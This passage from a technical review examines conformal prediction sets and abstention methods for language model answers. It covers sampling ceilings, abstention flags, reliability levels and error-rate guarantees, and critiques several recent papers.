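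If a developer can still change the sets, 200 human-labelled questions are usually more useful for calibration than for an audit. With a 90% target and continuous scores, calibrating on 200 human labels gives average coverage of 90% and long-run coverage of at least 86% with 95% confidence, compared with about 82% from the audit with 10 disagreements. The calibrated sets may have to be larger. An audit is more useful when the sets are already in use, or when the developer wants to know how far to trust an existing automatic guarantee.

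## Questions for which no acceptable answer is sampled

Accurate labels show a developer which sampled answers are acceptable, but they can't add an answer the model never gave. If all ten sampled answers to the Berlin Wall question were "1990" or "1991", no threshold would produce a set containing the right date.

The sampling ceiling is the share of questions for which at least one sampled answer is acceptable. A prediction set contains only sampled answers, so coverage can't exceed this share. Azizi calls this share matchability.

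The ceiling depends on the number of samples, $K$. If the model gives an acceptable answer to question $x$ with probability $p(x)$ each time, independently of its other answers, the ceiling is the average over questions

$$\pi_K = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - (1 - p(X))^K\right].$$

Suppose that $p$ is 0.5 for 60% of questions, 0.05 for another 20% and 0.0001 for the last 20%. The ceiling then rises quickly at first and very slowly later:

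| Samples per question | 1 | 10 | 50 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling ceiling | 31% | 68% | 79% | 82% |

Real models show the same pattern. Azizi varied the number of samples from 5 to 50 in 26 model-dataset combinations whose ceiling started below 90%. The extra samples raised the ceiling by 3 to 14 percentage points. The first five extra samples added 2.2 points on average, while five more near the end of the range added only 0.3.

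*Inside-Out* (2025) describes cases in which a model never generated the correct answer in 1,000 samples but still ranked it above every incorrect candidate. The limit that sampling places on coverage can therefore understate the model's knowledge.

### How the conformal proof treats these questions

A calibration question with no acceptable sampled answer gets the worst possible score, usually infinity. With 99 calibration questions and a 90% target, ten such questions are enough to make the threshold infinite.

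The formal prediction set then contains every possible answer, including those the model never gave. This set always contains the correct answer, so the theorem remains true. But no developer can return every possible answer, so the user receives only the sampled ones, whose coverage equals the sampling ceiling.

Xu and colleagues state that the target must be below the share of calibration questions whose correct answer was sampled. A ceiling slightly above the target doesn't ensure this, because the share varies between calibration sets. If the true ceiling is 91%, a set of 99 calibration questions has a 40% chance of making a 90% target unreachable. With a ceiling of 95%, the chance is about 3%.

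Some methods avoid infinite scores. Azizi's cumulative score normally lies between 0 and 1, and an unsampled answer gets a score of 1. Leaving aside the adjustment for uncertainty, the threshold rises to 1 when too many calibration questions have this score, and the sets then include every sampled answer. A new question with no acceptable sample also gets a score of 1. Because this score does not exceed the threshold, the question counts as a success under the rank argument, even though every answer in its set is wrong.

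Another option is to include an "anything else" element in the set. Mouzouni uses an abstention flag this way, so the guarantee becomes that a set contains either an acceptable answer or a warning that there may be none.

### ConU's assumption

ConU, the method of Wang and colleagues, avoids the problem by assumption. It requires every calibration question to have at least one correct sample, and assumes the same of every new question. The guarantee is then about coverage among such questions. For all questions together,

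$$\text{coverage} = \text{sampling ceiling} \times \text{coverage among questions with an acceptable sample}.$$

If the ceiling is 40%, a method that covers 90% of the questions with an acceptable sample covers 36% of all questions.

The method requires every calibration question to have a correct sample. Once a developer has removed the questions that lack one, the remaining questions are no longer exchangeable with the ones users ask. Filtering new questions the same way would require knowing their answers. Wang and colleagues rely on exchangeability when they argue in an appendix that it is safe to assume a new question has a correct sample. They reason that because none of the $N$ calibration questions lacks one, a new question should lack one with a probability of at most $1/(N+1)$, but this bound doesn't follow when the calibration set has been filtered.

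With a 90% target, ConU's coverage was at least 90% in all 28 combinations of seven models and four datasets. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, coverage reached 100% with LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, although this model's most likely answer was correct only 38% of the time. With a 99% target, coverage was at least 99% in every combination. Ten samples from these models are unlikely to include a correct answer to 99% of difficult medical questions, so the test sets probably left out questions for which no sampled answer was correct. If so, the results can't show how often a user would receive a set containing only wrong answers.

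Wang and colleagues acknowledge that practical use would require a way to check whether the correct answer has been sampled. Azizi proves a similar guarantee but states the restriction explicitly. If the developer calibrates only on questions with an acceptable sampled answer, coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ among new questions that also have one, and the ceiling limits coverage for the rest.

### The lowest achievable error level

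Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, keep the failures in the calibration set and use them to estimate how low the error level can go. Let $l_i = 1$ if none of the $K$ samples for calibration question $i$ is acceptable, and 0 otherwise. Their minimum risk level is

$$\alpha_l = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} l_i,$$

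and $1 - \alpha_l$ is an estimate of the sampling ceiling.

Their theorem promises coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ whenever $\alpha \ge \alpha_l$, but this condition is slightly too weak. The method makes the sets larger until the number of calibration misses $m$ satisfies

$$\frac{m + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

where the added 1 allows for the possibility that the new question is also a miss. Even when the sets include every sample, $\sum l_i$ misses remain. A valid threshold therefore exists only if

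$$\alpha \;\ge\; \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} l_i + 1}{n+1} \;=\; \alpha_l + \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

Suppose that 10 of 99 calibration questions have no acceptable sample. Then $\alpha_l$ is 10%, and the theorem would permit a 90% target. But the method has no valid threshold for this target, because it requires an error level of at least 11/100. The rank argument also rules out the target, since it allows at most nine questions without an acceptable sample. The mistake appears to come from the derivation, where the unknown new question is meant to count as a miss but the final formula counts it as a success.

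The missing term made no practical difference in the experiments because they used about 2,000 calibration questions per dataset, which made $1/(n+1)$ about 0.05 percentage points. It matters more to a developer with only 99 calibration questions, for whom it is 1 percentage point.

A larger problem for small calibration sets is that $\alpha_l$ is only an estimate. If the true ceiling is 85%, about 6% of calibration sets with 99 questions contain nine or fewer failures. These sets pass even the corrected check for a 90% target, although coverage can't exceed 85%. This doesn't contradict the conformal guarantee, which averages over all calibration sets, including the other 94%, where the threshold is infinite and the formal set contains everything. But the guarantee doesn't apply if a developer uses the system only when the check passes. To be 95% confident that the ceiling is at least 90%,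 the developer needs at most four failures among the 99 questions.

Li and colleagues tested five open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on six datasets that included medical and financial questions, drawing 20 samples per question. Coverage generally fell below the target when the chosen error level was below $\alpha_l$, and was otherwise close to or above it. The estimated ceiling was generally higher than the accuracy of the model's most likely answer, so the samples often contained a correct answer when the model's first choice was wrong.

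### Estimating the probability of unseen answers

The minimum risk level describes a whole dataset and doesn't identify the questions that lack an acceptable sample. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, look for them by estimating each question's missing mass, the total probability of all the answers that the model could give but hasn't given yet. The classic Good–Turing estimate is

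$$\hat\theta = \frac{N_1}{t},$$

where $t$ is the number of samples and $N_1$ is the number of different answers that appeared exactly once. Many one-off answers suggest that there are others still to come. For the Berlin Wall question, only "9 November 1989" appeared exactly once in ten samples, so the estimated missing mass is 10%. After the date formats merge, no answer appears exactly once and the estimate drops to zero.

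The CPQ method adds an "everything else" element that a prediction set can include alongside sampled answers. A sampled answer's score is 1 minus its estimated probability, so it lies between 0 and 1. "Everything else" scores $2 - \hat\theta$, which lies between 1 and 2, and a calibration question whose correct answer was never sampled gets the same score. Because these scores are finite, the threshold is finite whenever there are enough calibration questions for the target coverage. CPQ guarantees that a set contains the correct answer or "everything else" at least $1-\alpha$ of the time.

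Suppose the correct answer is missing from the samples for 20% of calibration questions and the target coverage is 90%. The threshold must then be high enough to cover about half of those questions, so it lies above 1. Every set therefore includes all the sampled answers, and the sets for the questions with the highest missing mass also include "everything else".

This works well if missing mass tends to be high when the correct answer is missing. It fails when a model repeats the same wrong answer. If all ten samples say "1990", the estimated missing mass is zero and the question scores 2, the worst possible score. If more than about a tenth of the calibration questions are like this, the threshold becomes 2 and every set includes "everything else". Noorani and colleagues derive their score for an ideal model that gives each answer with the probability that it is correct. The coverage guarantee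 holds without this assumption, but the method relies on it to identify the questions whose correct answer is missing.

CPQ also sets how many samples each question gets. It uses $2N_2/t^2$ to estimate how much one more sample would reduce the missing mass, where $N_2$ is the number of answers that appeared exactly twice, and stops sampling when this estimate becomes small. In the Berlin Wall example, only "1990" appeared twice, so the estimated reduction is 2/100, or two percentage points. The estimate is the same after the date formats merge, even though the estimated missing mass is then zero and can't fall further. Noorani and colleagues acknowledge that both the missing mass and its reduction are hard to estimate from very few samples.

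In their experiments, an answer was correct only if it matched the reference exactly after normalisation. They gave the same "everything else" element to two earlier methods, the one by Quach and colleagues and SCOPE-Gen, and matched the average number of samples. The table shows the share of sets that needed the element, with a lower share being better:

| Task and target | CPQ | Quach and colleagues | SCOPE-Gen |
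|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising geometric shapes, 60% | 7% | 40% | 38% |
| GSM8K, 95% | 16% | 70% | 61% |
| Reasoning about dates, 70% | 25% | 32% | 51% |

Azizi obtained much worse results from CPQ's calibration step with 50 samples per question and a 90% target. The step added "everything else" to every set in 24 of 29 combinations of model and dataset. The Good–Turing estimate was also barely better than chance at identifying questions without an acceptable sample, with an AUROC of 0.55, while a classifier trained on other combinations of model and dataset reached 0.78. The experiment did not include CPQ's adaptive sampling, which may partly explain the worse results. The type of question probably matters too, because wrong answers to reasoning problems tend to differ from one another, while a model can repeat the same false fact in all 50 samples.

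### Predicting which questions a model can answer

Azizi's main experiment measures the sampling ceiling for three open models with roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters. Each model wrote five clarified versions of a question and answered each version ten times. With a 90% coverage target, these were the ceilings on the test questions:

| Dataset | Qwen3-8B | Ministral-3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
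| AmbigInst (ambiguous instructions) | 100% | 88.0% | 93.5% |
| TriviaQA | 81.1% | 81.1% | 67.8% |
| OpenNQ | 70.0% | 73.3% | 55.6% |
| AmbigQA | 66.7% | 73.3% | 63.3% |
| PopQA | 53.3% | 48.7% | 37.3% |
| SimpleQA | 36.7% | 34.0% | 20.7% |

Coverage equalled the ceiling in 16 of the 18 combinations. The exceptions were Qwen3-8B and Ministral-3-8B on AmbigInst, with coverage of 93.5% and 85.9%. Sixteen of the 18 ceilings were below the 90% target, so in most cases the sets included every answer sampled from the model, and a better score function could not have raised coverage.

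Even so, the sets were small. On SimpleQA they averaged between 1.66 and 2.31 groups of answers, although each model had answered every question 50 times. These models mostly repeated one or two wrong answers. The ceilings on this dataset are low partly because its makers chose questions that had proved difficult for GPT-4. A stricter matching rule than Azizi's would probably lower the ceilings further.

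To identify questions that a model can answer, Azizi trained a classifier on features of the question itself, such as its embedding, length and first word. It makes its prediction before the model generates any answers. The method then calibrates only on questions that the classifier expects to have an acceptable sample. Let $\rho$ be the share of questions in this predicted-answerable group that have none. Azizi proves that coverage within the group satisfies

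$$1 - \alpha - \rho \;\le\; \text{coverage} \;\le\; 1 - \rho.$$

The upper bound holds because no set can cover the share $\rho$ of questions with no acceptable sample. For the lower bound, at least $1-\alpha$ of the questions in the group score at or below the threshold, by the rank argument. At most a share $\rho$ of the group can do so without having an acceptable sample, so at least $1-\alpha-\rho$ are covered.

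A separate test covered five models, adding Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, on the same six datasets. The bounds in the last column follow from the theorem for a 90% target:

| Probability the classifier must predict | Questions selected | Selected questions without an acceptable sample | Bounds on coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97% | 32.9% | 57.1% to 67.1% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 26.5% | 63.5% to 73.5% |
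| 0.7 | 19% | 16.1% | 73.9% to 83.9% |

Even the strictest setting, which sets aside four fifths of the questions, can't reach 90% on average. Reaching 90% would require the classifier to select questions of which at most 10% lack an acceptable sample.

In the main evaluation of this approach, also with five models, average coverage was 0.74 in the predicted-answerable group and 0.65 over all questions. The difference comes from selecting easier questions, not from better sets for any particular question. The averages also exclude 42 of 120 evaluations, in which the classifier had only one type of example to learn from or predicted poorly. Azizi used the calibration labels to choose which evaluations to exclude, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to the remaining 78.

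The classifier works as well as it does partly because models tend to fail on the same questions. For about 81% of questions, any two of the three smaller models either both produced an acceptable sample or both failed to. If their failures were independent, this would have happened for only 50% to 53% of questions.

### Larger and stronger models

A larger model raised the ceiling modestly. Azizi generated new answers with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, using the same questions and number of samples. Over all 2,104 questions, the ceiling rose from 61.1% to 66.0%. It rose by 13.5 points on AmbigQA, but by 4.4 on PopQA and 1.6 on SimpleQA, where it reached 36.6%.

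Combining models also helped somewhat. Adding Phi-4's samples to those of four other models raised the average ceiling from 62.9% to 76.6%, compared with 71.3% for Phi-4 alone.

In a small pilot with a stronger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the ceiling was 63% on SimpleQA, 67% on PopQA and 77% on OpenNQ. Each dataset had only 30 test questions, so each figure has a standard error of eight or nine points. The SimpleQA ceiling is still far above the 36.6% for Qwen3-32B, so a newer model of similar total size may do much better.

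On MMLU, Mouzouni's sets for GPT-4.1 covered 83.8% of questions. Among questions with an acceptable sample, coverage was at least 94.9% for every model and benchmark in the main experiments. The share of MMLU questions with an acceptable sample, which is the ceiling on coverage, must therefore be between 83.8% and $83.8/0.949 = 88.3\%$ for GPT-4.1. By the same calculation, the ceiling for GPT-4.1-nano is between 71.2% and 75.0%.

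These ceilings are low for a test with four options. Ten random guesses would include the right option for $1 - 0.75^{10}$, or 94%, of questions. GPT-4.1 has a lower ceiling because it usually repeats the same option, right or wrong. A high ceiling can therefore come from varied guesses as well as from knowledge, so it is weak evidence of a model's quality unless the accuracy of the model's top answer is also known.

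*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) suggests that letting a model reason before it answers could raise the ceiling for factual questions. Frontier models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts tested, but failed to recall 26% to 34% of them when answering directly and 11% to 12% when reasoning first. These figures aren't sampling ceilings, but they indicate that many missing answers are stored in the model. Azizi turned off reasoning mode when comparing Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-32B, so the comparison may understate what the larger model can do.

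### Why exact match lowers the ceiling

The sampling ceiling also depends on the acceptance rule. When every exact match is also a semantic match, the exact-match ceiling is no higher than the semantic ceiling, and the lowest achievable error level under exact match is no lower than under semantic match.

The Berlin Wall example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that for every question in a dataset, the model gives the correct answer half the time but uses the reference wording only a tenth of the time. With ten samples per question, the two ceilings are

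$$1 - 0.5^{10} = 99.9\% \quad\text{for semantic match}, \qquad 1 - 0.9^{10} = 65.1\% \quad\text{for exact match}.$$

With the same samples, a 90% target is therefore easy to reach under semantic match but impossible under exact match. Raising the exact-match ceiling to 90% would take 22 samples per question. If the model never used the reference wording, no number of samples would be enough.

Li and colleagues found the same effect when they varied how similar an answer had to be to the reference. A stricter requirement raised the lowest achievable error level and lowered the accuracy of the model's single most likely answer by even more, so the gap between that accuracy and the highest achievable coverage grew. A model that words its answers in several ways is more likely to match the reference at least once in 20 samples than with a single answer.

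## Coverage of a set and accuracy of a single answer

Coverage can exceed accuracy even when both use the same acceptance rule, because a prediction set can contain a correct answer when the top answer is wrong.

With a rank score, the difference is easy to write down. Let $S$ be the place of the first acceptable answer in a question's frequency ranking, and $M$ the threshold, so that each set contains the top $M$ answers. Then

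$$\underbrace{P(S \le M)}_{\text{coverage}} = \underbrace{P(S = 1)}_{\text{top-answer accuracy}} + P(2 \le S \le M).$$

When the threshold is 1, the last term is zero and coverage equals top-answer accuracy. When the threshold is higher, coverage also counts questions whose first acceptable answer is in places 2 to $M$. This assumes both measures check the same wording of each answer.

The draw of calibration questions can determine whether coverage equals accuracy or can exceed it. GPT-4.1-nano's top answer is right for about 90% of GSM8K problems. Mouzouni set a 90% coverage target and randomly split the model's results into calibration and test questions 100 times. In 82 splits, the threshold was 1 and coverage equalled accuracy; in the other 18, the threshold was 2 and coverage could be higher.

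### From 900 covered questions to 500 exact matches

In the earlier hypothetical example, 900 of 1,000 prediction sets contained a semantic match. Suppose that the top answer is a semantic match for 800 of these questions and an exact match for 500. Semantic coverage is then 90% and exact-match accuracy is 50%. The 1,000 questions divide as follows:

| Outcome | Questions | What could improve it |
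|---|---|---|
| The model never sampled a semantic match | 80 | more samples or a better model |
| It sampled one, but the set left it out | 20 | a larger set |
| The set has one, but only in second place | 100 | a better ranking |
| The top answer is right but worded differently | 300 | a different acceptance rule |
| The top answer is an exact match | 500 | nothing needed |

Coverage counts the last three rows as successes, while exact-match accuracy counts only the last row. Of the 40-point gap, 10 points come from returning two answers instead of one, and 30 come from differences in wording. Better ranking could recover the 10 points, but greater factual accuracy would not recover the 30 if the model kept writing dates in the wrong format.

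This division can depend on which change is made first. Going from sets to top answers loses 100 questions, and then changing to exact match loses 300. In the other order, changing to exact match loses 300 questions, because 600 sets contain an exact match, and going to top answers loses 100. The two orders agree in this example, but if 650 sets contained an exact match, the losses in the second order would be 250 questions from wording and 150 from the use of sets. The orders can disagree because a set may contain the right date twice, with the reference wording in second place.

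### What an abstention flag adds

Mouzouni reports coverage in two ways. Raw coverage requires an acceptable answer in the set. The other version also counts a question as a success if the model never sampled an acceptable answer and the set contains an abstention flag. These are the results for GPT-4.1 with ten samples per question and a 90% target:

| Benchmark | Threshold | Top-answer accuracy | Raw coverage | Coverage with credit for flags | Sets with a flag |
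|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1 | 95.6% | 95.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| MMLU | 2 | 79.8% | 83.8% | 98.0% | 88.6% |
| Film recommendations | 2 | 76.8% | 79.2% | 97.6% | 89.6% |
| HumanEval | 2 | 64.6% | 70.7% | 96.3% | 72.0% |

The last two HumanEval figures come from a second run of the generated programs, in which raw coverage was 72.0%. On the three benchmarks with a threshold of 2, including the runner-up adds two to six points to accuracy, while crediting flags adds 14 to 24 points to raw coverage.

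The flag appears so often because it is ranked directly after the last sampled candidate. If seven samples choose option B and three choose C, the order is B, C, flag, and a threshold of 2 gives a set containing B and C. If all ten samples choose B, the order is B, flag, and the same threshold includes the flag. With a threshold of 2, a set therefore contains the flag exactly when all ten samples agree.

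From the published percentages, it is possible to work out what happened on each of the 500 MMLU test questions:

| The ten samples | Place of the right answer | Questions | Measures that count it as a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| all agree | first | 372 | accuracy and both kinds of coverage |
| all agree | never sampled | 71 | only coverage with credit for flags |
| disagree | first | 27 | accuracy and both kinds of coverage |
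| disagree | second | 20 | both kinds of coverage |
| disagree | lower, or never sampled | 10 | none |

Of the 443 flags, 372 (84%) are on questions that GPT-4.1 answered correctly. A user who ignored every flagged answer would lose 372 right answers to avoid 71 wrong ones. The flags satisfy the guarantee, since only ten questions (2%) have neither a right answer nor a flag. Across the 15 main combinations of model and benchmark, this share was at most 7.6%, within the 10% limit. But flagging every set would reduce this share to zero. Mouzouni calls the flag blunt and recommends checking raw coverage when the threshold is above 1.

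A coverage figure can also include the same kind of credit without any flag, as with Azizi's cumulative score. When Mouzouni tested two frequency-based scores on MMLU, every question was within the threshold, but the sets contained a right answer for only 72% to 84% of questions, depending on the model. Readers should check that a coverage figure was computed from the sets, not the scores.

### The reliability level

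When the threshold is 1, a developer can return just the top answer. Mouzouni's reliability level is the highest coverage target for which this happens. If the top answer is acceptable for $m$ of the $n$ calibration questions, the threshold is 1 as long as the rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ is at most $m$, so

$$\text{reliability level} = \frac{m}{n+1}.$$

With 80 acceptable top answers to 99 calibration questions, the level is 80%.

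This does not guarantee that the top answer will be right at least 80% of the time. The rank argument requires the user to choose the target before seeing the calibration scores, but the reliability level is calculated from those scores, so an easy calibration set produces a high level. The formula is almost the same as accuracy on the calibration questions, $m/n$, and Mouzouni describes the level as a point estimate, not a lower bound. On average the level is slightly below the true accuracy, but with 82 or 500 calibration questions, the level from a single set overstates the true accuracy 40% to 47% of the time.

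For a lower bound, Mouzouni uses the Clopper–Pearson method, which finds the lowest true accuracy that is still reasonably consistent with the observed count. For 80 right answers out of 99, the 95% lower bound is about 73%. These are the results for GPT-4.1, with its accuracy on the separate test questions:

| Benchmark | Reliability level | 95% lower bound | Top-answer accuracy on test questions |
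|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.6% | 92.9% | 95.6% |
| MMLU | 83.4% | 80.6% | 79.8% |
| Film recommendations | 75.4% | 68.9% | 76.8% |
| HumanEval | 69.9% | 61.4% | 64.6% |

A developer who required 65% accuracy on HumanEval would approve GPT-4.1 based on its reliability level but not based on the lower bound. Accuracy on the test problems was just under 65%. On MMLU, test accuracy was slightly below even the lower bound, but this doesn't show that the bound is wrong, because accuracy on 500 test questions has a standard error of 1.8 points.

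### Flags on fewer questions

A flag is more useful if it appears mainly on questions whose right answer is missing. Define a flag's precision as the share of flagged questions for which the model sampled no acceptable answer. Then, for any one dataset,

$$\text{coverage with credit} = \text{raw coverage} + \text{flag rate} \times \text{precision}.$$

For GPT-4.1 on MMLU, this is $83.8\% + 88.6\% \times 16.0\% = 98.0\%$. A method can therefore reach a high total by flagging precisely or just by flagging often.

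Azizi tested CPQ's calibration step by comparing four rules for adding flags, with a target of 90% for coverage with credit. The first rule uses a trained detector, the classifier fitted on other combinations of model and dataset, whose 15 features include the sizes of the two largest answer groups. The second uses how much the answers to a single version of the question disagree. The third uses the Good–Turing estimate of missing mass, and the fourth uses CPQ's calibration step.

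| Rule | Coverage with credit | Questions flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained detector | 92.4% | 45.9% | 56.9% |
| Disagreement within a version | 91.8% | 50.6% | 48.1% |
| Good–Turing estimate | 98.9% | 87.8% | 37.1% |
| CPQ calibration step | 98.7% | 84.8% | 38.4% |

The Good–Turing rule has the highest coverage with credit, but its flags are the least useful. Raw coverage averaged 65.2% in this experiment, so the model failed to sample an acceptable answer for at most about 35% of questions. Flagging questions at random would have been almost as precise as the Good–Turing rule. The trained detector met the target with about half as many flags, but 43% of them were on questions for which the model had sampled an acceptable answer.

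A small pilot with a stronger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, showed a similar problem. Averaged over three datasets, raw coverage was 68.9% and coverage with credit was 97.8%, but 82.2% of the sets had a flag and flag precision was only 35.8%. Azizi recommends reporting raw coverage, coverage with credit and the flag rate together. Top-answer accuracy should also be reported, because none of these three measures how often a user who reads only one answer gets a correct one.

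### One answer compared with twenty

Li and colleagues found that a stricter similarity cut-off widens the gap between single-answer accuracy and the sampling ceiling. They generated the single answer with beam search, which looks for the most probable text, but drew the 20 samples at random, with a setting that encourages variety.

Li and colleagues conclude that a single answer makes poor use of what the model can produce. They may be right, but a wider gap under a stricter cut-off is weak evidence for this. Drawing 20 samples gives the model more chances to find the right wording, but it also gives the acceptance rule more chances to accept a false answer. If the rule had an independent 2% chance of accepting each false answer, it would accept at least one of 20 false answers $1 - 0.98^{20}$, or 33%, of the time. Real errors are less independent because models repeat themselves, but the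 comparison still favours the larger number of answers.

Other experiments found smaller gaps. With 20 samples per question, GPT-4.1 gave the right option at least once for 84.8% of Mouzouni's MMLU questions, five points above its top-answer accuracy. Azizi tested four smaller models on six datasets and found an average top-answer accuracy of 58.9%, coverage of 62.3% and a sampling ceiling of 62.9%. These models gave 50 answers per question, but at a setting that produces less variety. Azizi's lenient matching rule also probably reduced the effect of wording.

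Li and colleagues also argue that comparing sets with single answers is fair because a user can always pick the highest-confidence answer from a set. This makes a set at least as convenient as a single answer, but the coverage guarantee doesn't apply to the chosen answer. In the example with 1,000 questions, a user who always picked the top answer would be right 800 times. To be right 900 times, a user would have to recognise the right answer whenever it appeared in the set, and a user who could do that would need the guarantee less.

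### Controlling the errors among answered questions

A flag leaves the doubtful answers in the set. A system can instead return one answer when it is confident and say that it doesn't know when it isn't. For such a system, there are two different error rates:

$$P(\text{answered and wrong}) = P(\text{answered}) \times P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{answered}).$$

The rate on the left is the joint error rate, which counts wrong answers as a share of all questions. The last term is the conditional error rate, which counts them as a share of the questions the system answered. Suppose that the 1,000 questions in the example form a calibration set, and that the system answers only when its uncertainty is below a threshold. Four thresholds might give these results under semantic match:

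| Questions answered | Wrong answers | Joint error rate | Conditional error rate | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| 800 | 100 | 10% | 12.5% | 100 |
| 700 | 70 | 7% | 10% | 170 |
| 400 | 20 | 2% | 5% | 420 |

A 10% limit on the joint error rate permits the second threshold, although one in eight answers given at that threshold is wrong. A system that answered a tenth of the questions and got them all wrong would also meet this limit. Xu and colleagues make this objection to an earlier abstention method by Yadkori and others, which bounds the joint rate. Users can see whether the system has answered, so they need to know how likely a given answer is to be right.

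Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a method called CIC that controls the conditional rate. It works with any uncertainty score $U$ and any acceptance rule. For a threshold $t$, the conditional error rate is

$$R(t) = P(\text{wrong} \mid U \le t).$$

The developer lists the candidate thresholds in advance. For each one, CIC counts the calibration answers that pass, $n(t)$, and finds the share $\hat R(t)$ of them that are wrong. It then computes an upper confidence limit for the true rate and chooses the largest threshold whose limit is no higher than the target. One version of the limit comes from Hoeffding's inequality:

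$$\hat R(t) + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\gamma)}{2\,n(t)}},$$

where $\gamma$ is the probability that the limit is too low. The other version uses the Clopper–Pearson method, which is usually less cautious. To correct for testing many thresholds, CIC divides the overall failure probability among them. With 20 thresholds and an overall probability of 5%, each limit uses $\gamma = 0.05/20 = 0.0025$.

With a 10% target, only the strictest threshold in the table can pass. The system gives 400 answers at this threshold and 20 are wrong, so the Clopper–Pearson limit is about 9%. Hoeffding's limit is 13.7%, so none of the four thresholds passes if it is used instead. The threshold with 700 answers fails because its observed error rate is already 10%, so its upper limit is above the target. To be confident of meeting the target, the system must therefore withhold 250 more right answers than if it only had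 to meet the target on the calibration questions.

Error rates are harder to certify with small calibration sets. With 20 thresholds, certifying an error rate of at most 10% requires at least 57 accepted calibration answers in the Clopper–Pearson version and 300 in the Hoeffding version, even if none of those answers are wrong. If no threshold passes, CIC marks the target as unattainable.

Dong and Shinnou found that the method kept the conditional error rate within the chosen limits for seven language models, on multiple-choice and free-text questions. But the algorithm they print differs from the one in their theorem. It tries every uncertainty score in the calibration set as a threshold and doesn't tighten the limits to allow for this, so the proof doesn't apply to it. The proof also requires independent draws from one distribution, although they state their assumption as exchangeability.

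### Choosing how often to answer

In Conformal Abstention, a method by Xu and colleagues, the developer first chooses the share of questions to answer, $1-\alpha$. The method then sets the uncertainty threshold at the matching quantile of the calibration scores, which requires no labels. The rank argument shows that the system will answer at least that share of new questions on average, and hardly more.

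Labels are necessary to estimate how often the answers are right. Let $c$ be the number of correct answers among $n$ calibration questions, and $1-\beta$ the share of correct answers that the threshold retains, with a small correction. By Bayes' rule, Xu and colleagues obtain

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{answered}) \;\ge\; \frac{1-\beta}{1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}} \cdot \frac{c}{n}.$$

At the threshold where the system answers 700 of the 1,000 questions, it keeps 630 of its 800 correct answers, or about 79%. The formula gives $0.79/0.70 \times 0.80$, or about 90%, which matches the table.

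The formula treats $c/n$, the accuracy on the calibration questions, as the model's true accuracy. With 99 calibration questions and a true accuracy of 80%, $c/n$ has a standard deviation of four percentage points, so the bound can be several points too high for a given calibration set. Dong and Shinnou's confidence limits allow for this error. In a test with Gemma-3-4B-Instruct on simple factual questions, both the share answered and the share correct were above their calculated bounds over a wide range of thresholds. However, one dataset can't show how often the bound would fail elsewhere.

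When Xu and colleagues' system answered rather than abstained, it was correct 75.0% of the time on average across six datasets, the best result among the methods they compared. Its uncertainty score uses the model's internal representations, so a developer with only black-box access would need a different score.

### How much abstention can achieve

Mouzouni's MMLU results show the limits of using agreement between samples as an uncertainty score for a black-box model. If GPT-4.1 answered only when all ten samples agreed, the strictest threshold this score allows, it would answer 443 of the 500 questions and get 71 wrong. Its error rate on the questions it answered would be 16.0%, compared with 20.2% when it answers everything, and it would withhold 27 right answers along with 30 wrong ones. No threshold on this score brings the observed error rate down to 10%, so CIC would report a 10% target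 as unattainable. On the 71 questions it still gets wrong, GPT-4.1 gives the same wrong answer in all ten samples.

A system can also pass doubtful questions to another model instead of leaving them unanswered. Azizi tested this with the four smaller models and used Phi-4, which was more accurate on average, as the second model. Passing half of the questions to Phi-4 raised top-answer accuracy from 58.9% to 64.2% with the best practical rule, but Phi-4 achieved 66.9% by answering every question. Choosing perfectly which questions to pass on would have raised accuracy to about 73%, but the uncertainty scores were poor at identifying the questions that Phi-4 would get right and the first model wrong. For 6% of questions, passing them on would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one.
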